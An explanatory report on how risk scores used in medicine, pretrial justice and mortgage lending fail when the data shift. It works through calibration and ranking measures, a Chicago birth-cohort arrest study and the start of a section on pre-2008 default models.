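# How statistical models that rank people fail when the data change

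## Ranking people by score, and what it means for the data to change

A risk model is a formula that turns recorded facts about a person into a number, called a score. Developers fit the formula to past records that already contain the outcome, such as whether a patient returned to hospital within a month, a borrower stopped paying, or the police arrested a defendant again. An organisation then applies it to people whose outcome nobody knows yet, ranks them by score, and treats those at the top or bottom differently. Hospitals use scores to decide which patients a nurse should check on, lenders to decide who gets a loan, and welfare offices to decide whose application needs a closer look. In the United States, courts assess more than a million defendants a year with pretrial risk tools (Pollanen, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, 2026).

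The arrangement works only as long as the new people resemble those in the old records. Distribution shift is statisticians' term for any difference between the data used to build a model and the data an organisation later applies it to. Some shifts make the predicted probabilities wrong but leave the ranking intact. Others put people in the wrong order while the number of alerts per day looks normal. The way an organisation turns scores into decisions partly determines how much damage a shift does and whether anyone notices.

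### From a score to a decision

Under one common rule, staff act on everyone whose score reaches a fixed cut-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more. This cut-off reflects a judgement about harm, because surgeons who follow it accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. The rule does not limit how many women reach the cut-off in a given year.

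The alternative is to fix the number of places and go down the list until they run out. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a health system that automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for a care-management programme, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th. Under such a rule, the organisation sets the number of people in advance, so the implied cut-off, which is the score of the last person to get a place, depends on everybody else's score. This rule makes sense when money is short. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, prove that if each score equals the person's true probability of need, and the budget covers a share β of the population, the rule that reaches the most people in need takes everyone above the (1 − β)-quantile of the scores.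 With a budget for 5% of people, that means everyone above the 95th percentile.

Practitioners often combine the two. A hospital may choose a cut-off because it produces a manageable workload, and then keep that cut-off fixed. In a simulation for palliative care, *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (2021) set the cut-off so that 10% of eligible patients would trigger an alert, or about six alerts a day. Once a system like that is in use with a fixed cut-off, the share of patients who trigger an alert may not stay at 10%.

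Suppose a laboratory changes its equipment and every patient's score rises slightly. With a fixed cut-off, more patients pass it and the nurses' workload grows, whereas with a fixed number of places, the same patients are chosen and the change does no harm. Now suppose that an input stops being related to the outcome, but its values look the same as before. Staff pick the wrong people more often under either rule, and the number of patients flagged doesn't change. A fixed number of places keeps that number constant whatever happens, so it can never serve as a warning. Staff would have to watch the implied cut-off instead, which is the lowest score that gets a place.

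A change in the number of people above the cut-off matters because services have limited capacity. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, give an example: each of 100 people asks for a service with probability 0.1, or 0.6 if an alert has prompted them. Alerting the top 40% produces 30 requests on average. If the service can handle 40, ten slots go unused, and the best policy alerts the top 60%. If it can handle only 10 and chooses at random among those who ask, people with little need take slots from people with more, and the best policy alerts only the top 30%. So a fixed cut-off that suited the service when staff chose it can become too loose or too strict even if the model still ranks people just as well.

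### Four measures

For a person drawn at random, X is the recorded inputs, S is the score, and Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The base rate π is the share of people with Y = 1. At a cut-off t, the hit rate h is the share of people with the outcome who score t or more, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of people without the outcome who score t or more.

The flagged share is the proportion of all scored people who pass the cut-off:

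flagged share = P(S ≥ t) = πh + (1 − π)f

Precision is the proportion of those flagged people who have the outcome:

precision = P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t) = πh / [πh + (1 − π)f]

Ranking accuracy, which statisticians call discrimination, concerns the whole list and not one cut-off. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one random person with the outcome, with score S₁, and one without it, with score S₀:

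AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration applies when the score is meant as a probability. A model is calibrated if, among people with score s, a fraction s have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every value s that occurs

Two numbers describe how a model departs from perfect calibration. The ratio of observed to expected events is above 1 when scores are too low on average and below 1 when they are too high. The calibration slope is below 1 when scores are too spread out, with high scores too high and low scores too low, like those of an overconfident forecaster.

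ADNEX did well on some of these measures but not others. In 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, it ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.91, and its slope of 0.93 was also good. But its probabilities were too low, as 23% more tumours were malignant than they implied. At the 10% cut-off, it flagged 578 women (65%), of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, a precision of 72%.

The base rate appears in the formulas for flagged share and precision, but not in those for h, f or the AUC, which are calculated by treating people with and without the outcome as separate groups.

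### The kinds of shift

A model's data consist of pairs of inputs and outcomes, and probability theory allows two equivalent ways of splitting their joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The top line combines the mix of people, P(X), with the risk for each kind of person, P(Y | X). The bottom line combines the base rate, P(Y), with what people with and without the outcome look like, P(X | Y). Each kind of shift is defined by which of these pieces changed.

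In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones, where the diagnostic logic stays the same. In a base-rate shift, often called label shift or prior probability shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. The standard example is an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but those who have it look the same as before. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same inputs imply a different risk, for example because new guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same findings.

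Base-rate shift is often confused with concept shift because it also changes P(Y | X). For example, a cough is more likely to mean influenza during an epidemic. This report follows *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which uses "concept shift" only for cases in which both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) change. A base-rate shift changes everyone's odds by the same factor, so a formula can undo it, but a concept shift changes the relationship between X and Y in some unknown way, which is why *Shift Happens* (2021) describes it as hard to adapt to.

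Whether a pure covariate shift or a pure base-rate shift is plausible depends on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that prognosis usually runs from causes to effects, for example from age and cholesterol today to a heart attack in ten years. If a clinic sees a different mix of patients, P(X) changes, but the risk for each kind of patient should stay the same. Diagnosis usually runs from symptoms back to the disease that caused them, so a different mix of patients means a different P(Y). Van Amsterdam proves that the AUC does not change under a base-rate shift, and that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated under a covariate shift, provided the new people fall within the range of the old ones. The AUC can still change under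 a covariate shift, even when nothing is wrong with the model. If the new population contains more people with a risk near 50%, the AUC falls because there are fewer easy cases to tell apart.

To check the theory, van Amsterdam reused a published review of cardiovascular models, with 1,170 later evaluations of 342 models. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the evaluations were of diagnostic models, and the review had no calibration figures with which to test the other half of the claim. The calibration theorem also requires the score to be right for every combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues call practically unachievable. A real model is wrong for some combinations, and a covariate shift that makes those combinations more common will disturb its calibration.

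Pure shifts are idealisations. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) cites criticism that covariate shift and base-rate shift are each too simple for common problems, and uses a form of shift that covers both at once.

Measurement shift is different in kind, because the people need not have changed at all. What changes is how someone records or computes an input or an outcome: a new brand of glucose monitor, self-reported weight in place of a reading from a scale, a new code for the same diagnosis. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe the recorded value W of an input whose more exact value is X as

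W = ψ + θX + ε

where ψ is a constant offset, θ stretches or shrinks the scale and ε is random error. They then simulated models under many combinations of the three. In models with a single input, adding an offset left the average AUC at 0.70 and the calibration slope at 1, but the scores now overstated everyone's risk. Extra random error did more damage: the average AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the slope dropped to 0.38. More precise measurement than in the original data raised the AUC from 0.655 to 0.745, yet it too broke the calibration, with a slope of about 3, because the model had learned to make cautious predictions from poor data.

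An offset leaves the ranking unchanged only if it applies to everyone. If only one ward gets the new monitors, its patients move up the list relative to the rest. Measurement shift can also look like one of the other kinds of shift in the records alone. For example, a broader definition of the outcome raises the recorded base rate even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

### A worked example

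In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 10% have the outcome. At the chosen cut-off, the hit rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, so 400 of the 1,000 people with the outcome pass, as do 450 of the 9,000 without it. Staff therefore flag 850 people, and precision is 400/850, or 47%.

If the base rate halves while everything else stays the same, a pure base-rate shift, 500 people have the outcome and 200 of them pass. The other 9,500 people produce 475 false alarms, slightly more than before because more people are without the outcome. Staff flag 675 people, and precision falls to 30%. The AUC does not change, because a random person with the outcome is as likely as before to outscore a random person without it.

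If the organisation has 850 places to fill, the outcome depends on how scores are distributed just below the old cut-off. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the hit and false-alarm rates imply an AUC of about 0.84. The third column below shows the outcome under this assumption.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5%, same cut-off | Base rate 5%, 850 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
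| Of these, flagged | 400 | 200 | about 227 |
| Others flagged | 450 | 475 | about 623 |
| Total flagged | 850 | 675 | 850 |
| Precision | 47% | 30% | 27% |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With the fixed cut-off, staff can at least see that something has happened, because the number of flags drops from 850 to 675. With fixed places, they find 27 more of the people they are looking for but also get 148 more false alarms, and they can't detect the change from the number of flags because it stays at 850. In both cases, someone who tracks only precision could easily conclude that the model has decayed, even though it separates people as well as before.

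A rearrangement of the precision formula shows why the effect is so strong. Written as odds, that is, as the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, it becomes

odds of the outcome among flagged people = (h / f) × π / (1 − π)

The likelihood ratio, h/f, is 8 in the example. Multiplying it by odds of 1/9 gives 0.89, or a precision of 47%, and multiplying it by 1/19 gives 0.42, or 30%. Pollanen applies the same arithmetic to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess defendants. In data from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica published in 2016, the "high risk" flag for violence had a likelihood ratio of 4.3. This gives a precision of 47% at the local base rate of 17.3%, but 12% at a base rate of 3%, which is nearer the usual rate of violent re-arrest before trial. At 3%, the ratio would have to be above 32 for the flag to be right half the time.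 The projection assumes a pure base-rate shift, in which the ratio stays at 4.3 despite a narrower definition of violence and a different population.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

If the shift really is of that kind, a simple formula repairs the scores. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with inputs x has the outcome are

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × π / (1 − π)

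The bracket contains only P(X | Y), which a base-rate shift leaves alone. When the base rate moves from π to π′, only the last factor changes. Dividing the new equation by the old one and taking logarithms gives the correction for a calibrated score p:

log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = log[p / (1 − p)] + log[π′ / (1 − π′)] − log[π / (1 − π)]

In the example, the base-rate odds go from 1/9 to 1/19, so every person's odds shrink by a factor of 9/19, or 0.474. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, so the new odds are 0.474 and the new score is 0.474/1.474, or about 0.32. A score of 0.10 falls by half to 0.05, but 0.90 falls only to 0.81, so halving every score would be wrong. If the organisation's policy is to act at a probability of 0.50, people now need an old score of about 0.68 to qualify.

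The method works only if the original scores are calibrated and the new base rate is known. An algorithm by Saerens and colleagues estimates that rate from the new scores, without retraining the model. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out that this algorithm also assumes calibrated scores, which modern neural networks do not give. They found it very effective once they had calibrated the scores.

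The more serious danger is applying the correction to the wrong kind of shift. Suppose the share of people with the outcome halved because the office began to see younger, lower-risk applicants, which is a covariate shift. Someone with a score of 0.50 still has a 50% risk, and the correction would wrongly lower the score to 32%. The new records don't always show which shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which deals with estimating how common each outcome is in new data, notes that under its assumptions no amount of data can distinguish a base-rate shift from a covariate shift. The choice then depends on knowing how the change came about.

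### Why recalibration cannot repair a ranking

The base-rate correction is one case of recalibration, which means rescaling scores to match current frequencies without refitting the model. A common version fits

log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b × log[p / (1 − p)]

to recent outcomes. Setting b = 1 and a = log(9/19), or −0.75, reproduces the correction above. As long as b is positive, the new score is a strictly increasing function of the old one, and that fact alone fixes what recalibration can do.

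Let g be any strictly increasing function, and let two people have scores s and r. If s > r then g(s) > g(r), and if s = r then g(s) = g(r). Applying g to every score therefore keeps everyone in the same order. The AUC depends only on comparisons between pairs of people, so it doesn't change, and neither does the membership of the top 850. Pollanen extends the argument to cut-offs. The people with S ≥ t are exactly the people with g(S) ≥ g(t), so the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and their ratio stay the same when the cut-off changes from t to g(t).

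Recalibration doesn't change who gets one of a fixed number of places. It can greatly change who passes a fixed cut-off, such as 10%, because the scores change while the cut-off stays the same. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, whose probabilities had been too low, more women passed 10%. The hit rate rose and precision fell because the cut-off now reached further down the list, but the AUC stayed the same because the order of the list had not changed.

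The proof works only if the same strictly increasing function is applied to everyone's score. Isotonic regression, a popular method that fits a step-shaped curve, can give people with different scores the same new score, which loses some of the order. An agency that recalibrates each region separately uses several functions, so a person from one region can overtake a person from another. This may improve or harm the ranking, but it is more than rescaling because it uses new information, the person's region.

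### Failure signatures

A failure signature is an observable pattern in scores, flags or errors that points to a particular kind of failure. To count as one, a pattern has to be visible to the people who run the system, and it has to be likelier under one kind of change than under the others. "Performance fell" does not qualify. "The number of flags fell by a fifth, precision fell, and the AUC held" does, because it fits a lower base rate and does not fit a concept shift that has scrambled the order. The results above give a first set:

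| What changed | People flagged at a fixed cut-off | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate falls | Fewer | Unchanged | Scores too high, by a constant amount in log-odds |
| Mix of people (covariate shift) | More or fewer | Can rise or fall | Holds if the model was right for each kind of person |
| Link between inputs and outcome, same mix of people | Unchanged | Often falls | Breaks, in no fixed direction |
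| Constant offset in one input of a logistic model | Jumps up or down | Unchanged | Level wrong, slope about 1 |
| More random error in an input | Tends to rise at a high cut-off | Falls | Slope below 1 |

Hardly any row could be identified from a single column. Evaluations most often lead with the AUC, which does not show whether the scores are too high or too low overall. Van Calster and colleagues observe that if someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, no woman would reach the cut-off for advanced surgery, but the AUC would still be 0.91. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking either. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) recall the forecaster who gives everyone the same score, equal to the base rate. Those scores are perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one person from another. Precision depends on both the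 quality of the ranking and the rarity of the outcome, and the flagged share is calculated without using outcomes.

Even for ranking, the AUC can mislead, because it averages over the entire list while an organisation acts on one part of it. In a simulation that Chan and colleagues based on sepsis-warning data from eight New York hospitals, a model with an AUC of 0.806 delivered up to 22.8% more useful interventions than one with an AUC of 0.826, when each used its own best cut-off.

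The same divergence between measures occurs in deployed models. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities matched outcomes less closely because both the rate of kidney injury and the relationship between inputs and outcome had changed. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed this problem. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the AUC together with a calibration plot, the distribution of scores among people with and without the outcome, and a measure of net benefit, which weights false alarms by the harm they do and subtracts them from hits.

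These measures can be hard to interpret because outcomes arrive late, and the decision the score informed may alter some people's outcomes or leave them missing. Unchanged measures can also mislead. Van Amsterdam points out that if a model's AUC and calibration are both the same in a new hospital, the most likely explanation is that the new patients resemble the old ones, so the model has not yet been tested on a different population. For a diagnostic model, an AUC that stays the same while calibration changes is better evidence that the ranking will hold in other hospitals.

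## Arrest prediction across birth cohorts in Chicago

A birth cohort is a group of people born around the same time. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict arrest among Chicagoans born between 1979 and 1988, then applied them to Chicagoans born in the mid-1990s. The models predicted far too many arrests. The researchers use the term cohort bias for this systematic gap between a younger cohort's actual arrests and the number predicted by a model trained on an older cohort.

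This kind of test, on people from a later period than the training data, is called temporal validation. Its results are hard to interpret when a tool is already in use, because a judge who detains a high-scoring defendant prevents the arrest that the score predicted. In Chicago, no judge or police officer saw the scores, so the predictions could not affect the outcomes.

### The participants and the models

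The data come from the Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods, which enrolled more than 6,200 children in the mid-1990s. Interviewers assessed them at home in three rounds about two and a half years apart. Between 2011 and 2013 they returned to a random sample of third-round participants, and researchers later matched them by name and date of birth to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. The final sample had 1,057 people. Sampson, who led the later work, lists the loss of participants as a limitation in his final report to the US Justice Department, *Augmenting, Analyzing, and Archiving Criminal Trajectories in Four Birth Cohorts* (2025). His team did, however, use weights to keep the sample representative.

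The older cohort were 9, 12 or 15 when the project began, and the younger cohort were newborns. Based on percentages in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same sample, the younger cohort has roughly 350 people and the older roughly 700. The small size of the younger cohort matters for some of the results below.

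The models predict whether a person has at least one arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. Montana and colleagues used two sets of inputs. The "classic" set contains sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty (measured by receipt of welfare), and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's main caregiver. The full set has 35 inputs, including aggression, anxiety, household income, parents' education, and poverty and violent crime in the neighbourhood. Interviewers collected nearly all of this at about the same ages in both cohorts. The researchers fitted four kinds of model with each set: ordinary logistic regression, two variants (lasso and ridge) that shrink the coefficients so the model fits less noise, and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

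A developer could hardly have avoided a gap this wide between the cohorts. The last members of the older cohort turned 25 in 2013, when the younger cohort were already 17 to 19. A developer who waited for complete outcomes before fitting a model would have finished it just as the younger cohort reached the age at which the predictions start.

### How far the predictions overshot

To measure calibration, Montana and colleagues drew the best-fitting straight line through the origin:

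observed arrest (1 or 0) ≈ b × predicted probability

A slope b of 1 means the predictions are right on average. Unlike the calibration slope in the previous section, b also falls when all the predictions are too high, because the line has no intercept.

On the older cohort, the slope was 0.97 for logistic regression with the classic inputs and 0.99 for the lasso with the full set. On the younger cohort the same models had slopes of 0.53 and 0.64. If the model predicts p and the observed frequency is bp, the prediction is too high by a proportion of

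p / (bp) − 1 = 1/b − 1

This is 89% for b = 0.53 and 56% for b = 0.64. So when the classic model gave a group of younger people a 40% chance of arrest, about 21% of them were arrested. The line gives more weight to people with high predictions, so total predicted arrests did not exceed total actual arrests by exactly 89%. Ridge regression and random forests gave similar results.

Differences in the makeup of the cohorts can't explain the error. Neil and colleagues sorted participants by their pattern of arrests over time into a low group, with almost no arrests, and medium and high groups. Members of the older cohort had about three times the odds of being in the medium group rather than the low one. The odds ratio rose to 4.2 after the researchers adjusted for self-control, welfare receipt, sex, race and immigrant generation, and to 5.1 after they added 19 more risk factors. Based on childhood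 factors alone, the younger cohort should have had at least as many arrests as the older one, so the change in risk was, if anything, larger than the unadjusted difference.

### Why a new intercept is not enough

The simplest repair would be the base-rate correction, which subtracts the same amount from everyone's log-odds. In a logistic model, this means lowering the intercept, the constant to which the model adds each input's contribution. If only the base rate had changed, separate models fitted to the two cohorts would have different intercepts but the same coefficients, apart from sampling error.

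Montana and colleagues fitted the classic model to each cohort separately. The intercept fell from −0.77 in the older cohort to −1.70 in the younger. The coefficients for being male and for low self-control hardly changed, but the coefficient for having a single caregiver rose from 0.16 to 0.68. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with fewer arrests in the older cohort (−0.50) and more in the younger (+0.45).

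These coefficients show how an intercept correction would affect particular people. The table starts with a person whose inputs are all zero on the model's scale, then raises one input by one unit. The third column combines the old coefficients with the younger cohort's intercept.

| Input raised by one unit | Old model | Old model, new intercept | Model fitted to younger cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
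| None | 32% | 15% | 15% |
| Low self-control | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| Family poverty | 36% | 18% | 14% |
| Single caregiver | 35% | 18% | 26% |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | 22% | 10% | 22% |

The correction works almost perfectly for people with low self-control, but it would cut the prediction for children of first-generation immigrants by more than half, even though the old prediction was already about right.

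Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the comparison involves ten coefficients. But three differ with p-values below 0.01, which would be surprising if nothing had changed. Montana and colleagues add that which coefficients change depends on the model's inputs. This makes it hard to say which relationships changed, so adjusting one or two coefficients by hand would not be a safe way to repair an old tool.

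They conclude that correcting cohort bias takes more than an intercept adjustment. This is right for individual predictions, but the adjustment would still remove most of the 89% error, because an intercept refitted to recent outcomes makes the average prediction equal the average arrest rate. Predictions would still be too high for some kinds of people and too low for others.

Self-control separated people by their risk of arrest about as well in the 1990s cohort as in the 1980s cohort, although arrests were much less common in the later cohort. The coefficient for low self-control was 0.30 in one cohort and 0.33 in the other. In an article about his 2026 book, *Marked by Time*, Sampson writes that people from the 1980s cohort with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people from the 1990s cohort with low self-control, and infers that the meaning of self-control had changed.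 This example, which he often uses, illustrates a base-rate shift well, but the family variables are better evidence of a concept shift.

### Whether the order changed too

The classic model's AUC fell from 0.726 on the older cohort to 0.669 on the younger one, and the full lasso model's fell from 0.730 to 0.712. Neither fall is large for a sample of 350 younger people. If a fifth of them had an arrest, the margin of error for an AUC near 0.7 would be about ±0.07 by a standard formula, which is larger than either fall. A different mix of people could also have lowered the AUC.

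Montana and colleagues then compared two rankings of the younger cohort, one from a model trained on the older cohort and one from a model trained on the younger cohort itself. For the second model they used ten-fold cross-validation, so each person's score came from a model fitted to the nine-tenths of the cohort that excluded that person. Across the four methods and two sets of inputs, the two rankings shared on average only 53% of the people in the highest-risk quarter, compared with 25% expected for two random orderings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, ranged from 0.46 to 0.76.

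Rankings can disagree for reasons unrelated to social change, so for comparison the researchers ranked the older cohort with every combination of method and inputs. These rankings shared 65% to 98% of the top quarter, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. The researchers took this as a sign that the lower agreement across cohorts came from cohort bias and not from an inherent sensitivity to the choice of model.

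That inference does not account for sampling variation. The comparison of methods trains every model on the same sample of about 700 people, so chance features of that sample affect them all. The cross-cohort comparison uses two separate samples, one half the size of the other, and models trained on separate samples would produce different rankings even if nothing had changed between the cohorts. The right control would be to train one model on 350 people drawn at random from the older cohort and another on the rest, then measure how well the two agree. The published article does not include this control.

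A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. In logistic regression, the random error in a person's estimated log-odds has a variance of about k/(nw), where k is the number of inputs, n is the number of people in the training data and w is the average of p(1 − p), where p is each person's risk. If k is 35, n is 700 for the older cohort and 315 for the younger (nine-tenths of 350), and a third of the older cohort and a sixth of the younger have an arrest, the error variances are about 0.25 and 0.85. An AUC of 0.73 corresponds to a variance of about 0.75 in people's true log-odds. Even if only the base rate had changed, the two rankings would therefore have a correlation of about 0.6 and share a little over half of the top quarter.

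The published results fit this explanation in one respect. The lowest overlap, 44%, came from ordinary logistic regression on all 35 inputs, and the highest, 64%, came from the lasso on the same inputs. The people and the social change were the same in both cases, but the lasso suppresses noise.

The order may still have changed. The comparison of coefficients, which takes sampling error into account, suggests that some inputs now carry different weight. But the 53% figure doesn't measure how much reordering social change caused. Disagreement also doesn't show that the old ranking was worse. The old lasso model ranked people born a decade later about as well as it had ranked its own cohort, with an AUC of 0.712.

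### Race and cohort

Most research on bias in criminal justice tools concerns race, so Montana and colleagues checked whether racial bias explained the cohort bias. They repeated the calibration test separately for 386 Black participants, 424 Latino participants, and 242 who were white or from other groups. If the old model's error came only from inaccurate predictions for one group that had become more common, the other groups would show no error.

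Both models overpredicted arrest in the younger cohort for all three racial groups. The classic model was well calibrated for each group in the older cohort, with slopes between 0.95 and 1, but its slopes in the younger cohort were between 0.45 and 0.60, which means it overpredicted arrest by 67% to 122%. The lasso overpredicted by 43% to 79%. Neil and colleagues also found no significant interaction between race and cohort in the arrest patterns.

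A tool can pass a calibration check for every racial group and then fail for all of them a decade later. Montana and colleagues also say that the error cannot result from racial bias in the data or the algorithms. Their test doesn't fully establish that, because it checks predictions against arrests, which can themselves reflect racial bias. If the police arrested Black teenagers too readily in the 1990s and less so later, the change would show up as cohort bias. Sampson writes in an essay for Vital City that arrests fell most steeply among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youth, which is consistent with this possibility.

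### Crime or policing

An arrest depends on both something attracting police attention and an officer acting on it, and either could have changed between the cohorts. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026), Sampson says that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70% between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat, and that arrests for public disorder fell by more than 90%. His Vital City essay gives declines of 90% for drug arrests and nearly 100% for disorder arrests by 2020. A teenager who smoked a joint in public in 2012 was much less likely to be arrested than one who did so in 1998.

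Drug policing is only part of the explanation. When Montana and colleagues repeated their analysis without drug arrests, the results were nearly identical. Neil and colleagues found that between the ages of 17 and 24 the older cohort averaged 1.16 arrests per person and the younger 0.61. About two-thirds of this difference arose because fewer of the younger cohort belonged to the medium and high groups, and this held when they excluded drug arrests. The rest came mostly from the small group with the most arrests. Members of that group averaged 3.7 drug arrests each in the older cohort and 1.3 in the younger, while their arrests for violence and property crime barely differed between the cohorts.

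Even when drug arrests are left out, policing still affects arrests for other offences, such as disorder. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same data that attributed the differences between cohorts about equally to changes in criminal behaviour and changes in enforcement.

In *Crime and the Criminologists*, a review of Sampson's book in the Washington Free Beacon, Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute argues that the cohort result is partly a tautology, because if arrests fall across a whole society, each person's risk of arrest falls too, whether or not anyone behaves differently. The objection has force against Sampson's case against explaining crime by character, which is Lehman's target. It has less force against the finding about prediction, which Lehman accepts, because a tool that predicts arrest is wrong if arrests fall, whatever the reason. A uniform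 fall in arrests would also lower the model's intercept without reversing the sign of a coefficient.

The cause matters to a judge, who uses arrest as a stand-in for whether a defendant is dangerous. The old score suffered a concept shift as a prediction of arrest, but its error as a measure of offending came partly from a measurement shift, because the same conduct was now recorded less often. Suppose the classic model predicts 100 arrests and 53 occur. If the equal split is correct, half of the shortfall of 47 reflects policing, and there would have been about 76 arrests without the change in enforcement. The model would then overstate offending by roughly 30%, compared with 89% for arrests.

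### From a research sample to tools in use

Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) published a comment on the study in the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Sampson's book brought the finding to a wider audience in 2026. Sampson presents it as a warning about the tools that inform bail, probation and parole decisions. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to those tools because, unlike the Chicago models, they score people the police have already arrested, rely heavily on criminal history and often look only a year or two ahead.

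To test some of these differences, Montana and colleagues added an indicator of arrest at 17 or 18 and predicted arrest from 19 to 24. The slopes on the younger cohort improved to 0.60 for the classic model and 0.74 for the lasso, so overprediction fell to 67% and 35%. Results were similar when they predicted arrest only from 22 to 24, with arrests from 17 to 21 as an input, and when they restricted the test to people with very low self-control or to the quarter with the highest predicted risk. Criminal history therefore helps, probably because it already reflects how heavily the police were enforcing the law when a person was a teenager, but it does not remove the problem. The researchers call a test on people with arrests or convictions an important next step. Until someone runs it, the size of cohort bias in a courtroom tool can only be guessed.

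Prediction tools stay in use long enough for this problem to arise. New York City's pretrial agency developed an instrument in 2003 to predict whether defendants would miss court, and used it without an update until 2020. Montana and colleagues say gaps of ten or even more than fifteen years are common.

Whether an outdated score leads to worse decisions depends on how courts use it. Many tools sort defendants into relative tiers, and a judge who released a fixed share of defendants would choose the same people no matter how inflated the probabilities were. Sampson objects that absolute risk, rather than relative risk, is what matters, as in medicine, because the riskiest person in a group may still not be very risky. If judges treat "high risk" as a reason for detention, and the cut-off for that label dates from a period with twice as many arrests, they will detain people who would have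 been released under the original standard.

Montana and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is to measure the social forces that affect a whole cohort and add them as inputs. They tried this with census data on each participant's neighbourhood at ages 9, 13 and 17, but it made no difference to the bias. The second is to give recent records more weight in training. The third, and most straightforward, is to update the models more often. Sampson argues in Vital City that updating alone won't solve the problem, because models also have to account for how the risk factors change.

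Updating also has limits. By 2023 many of the falling arrest trends had levelled off or reversed, so a tool refitted to the years with the fewest arrests could have predicted too few. Giving more weight to recent records also bases the model on fewer people. A model fitted only to the 350 younger Chicagoans would have been up to date, but its ranking would have depended much more on who happened to be in the sample.

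## Mortgage default models before and after the 2008 housing crisis

Unlike the Chicago predictions, statistical models of mortgage default were used in practice by lenders, investors and rating agencies in the United States, some of which changed how they worked because they relied on the models. Those models failed on a large scale before the housing crisis of 2008. In one large database of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records), a third of the loans issued in 2006 defaulted within two years, while a model fitted to loans from the late 1990s predicted about 8%.

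Economists disagree about the cause. One explanation is that lenders stopped checking borrowers carefully once they could sell the loans on. The other is that the risk of the same loan depends on how house prices and employment change. They suggest different remedies, particularly on whether a lender should train its model on a longer history.

Both use two inputs common to nearly every mortgage model. A FICO score summarizes a person's credit history as a number, usually between 500 and 800, with higher scores for safer borrowers. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the home's value, so someone who pays 10% of the price up front has a ratio of 90%.

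### What lenders stopped finding out

Securitisation means bundling loans and selling them to investors. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) argues that this increase changed what a given credit score meant.

The argument depends on a distinction between hard information, such as a FICO score or a tax return, and soft information, such as a loan officer's sense that an applicant may soon lose a job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Investors can verify only the hard information. Soft information takes time and money to collect, but a lender that keeps its loans has a reason to collect it, because the lender bears the loss if a borrower defaults.

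A lender that sells its loans has less reason to screen applicants carefully. If investors paid a price that assumed careful screening, the lender could also approve bad applicants and sell their loans at the same price. Investors expect this, so they pay less for every loan with the same recorded features. A careful lender then gets no more for its loans than a careless one, so it stops paying for the extra checks. In the researchers' mathematical model, lenders screen efficiently only while the share of loans sold stays below a threshold.

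In a hypothetical example, 100 people with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio apply for mortgages. An interview would reveal serious problems in 20 of them, half of whom would default. Of the other 80, 10% would default. A lender that interviews applicants rejects the 20 and has 8 defaults among 80 loans, a rate of 10%. A lender that skips the interviews lends to all 100 and has 18 defaults, a rate of 18%. A model fitted to the first lender's records predicts a 10% default rate for both lenders. Those records don't show the higher risk because the 20 rejected applicants never received loans. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

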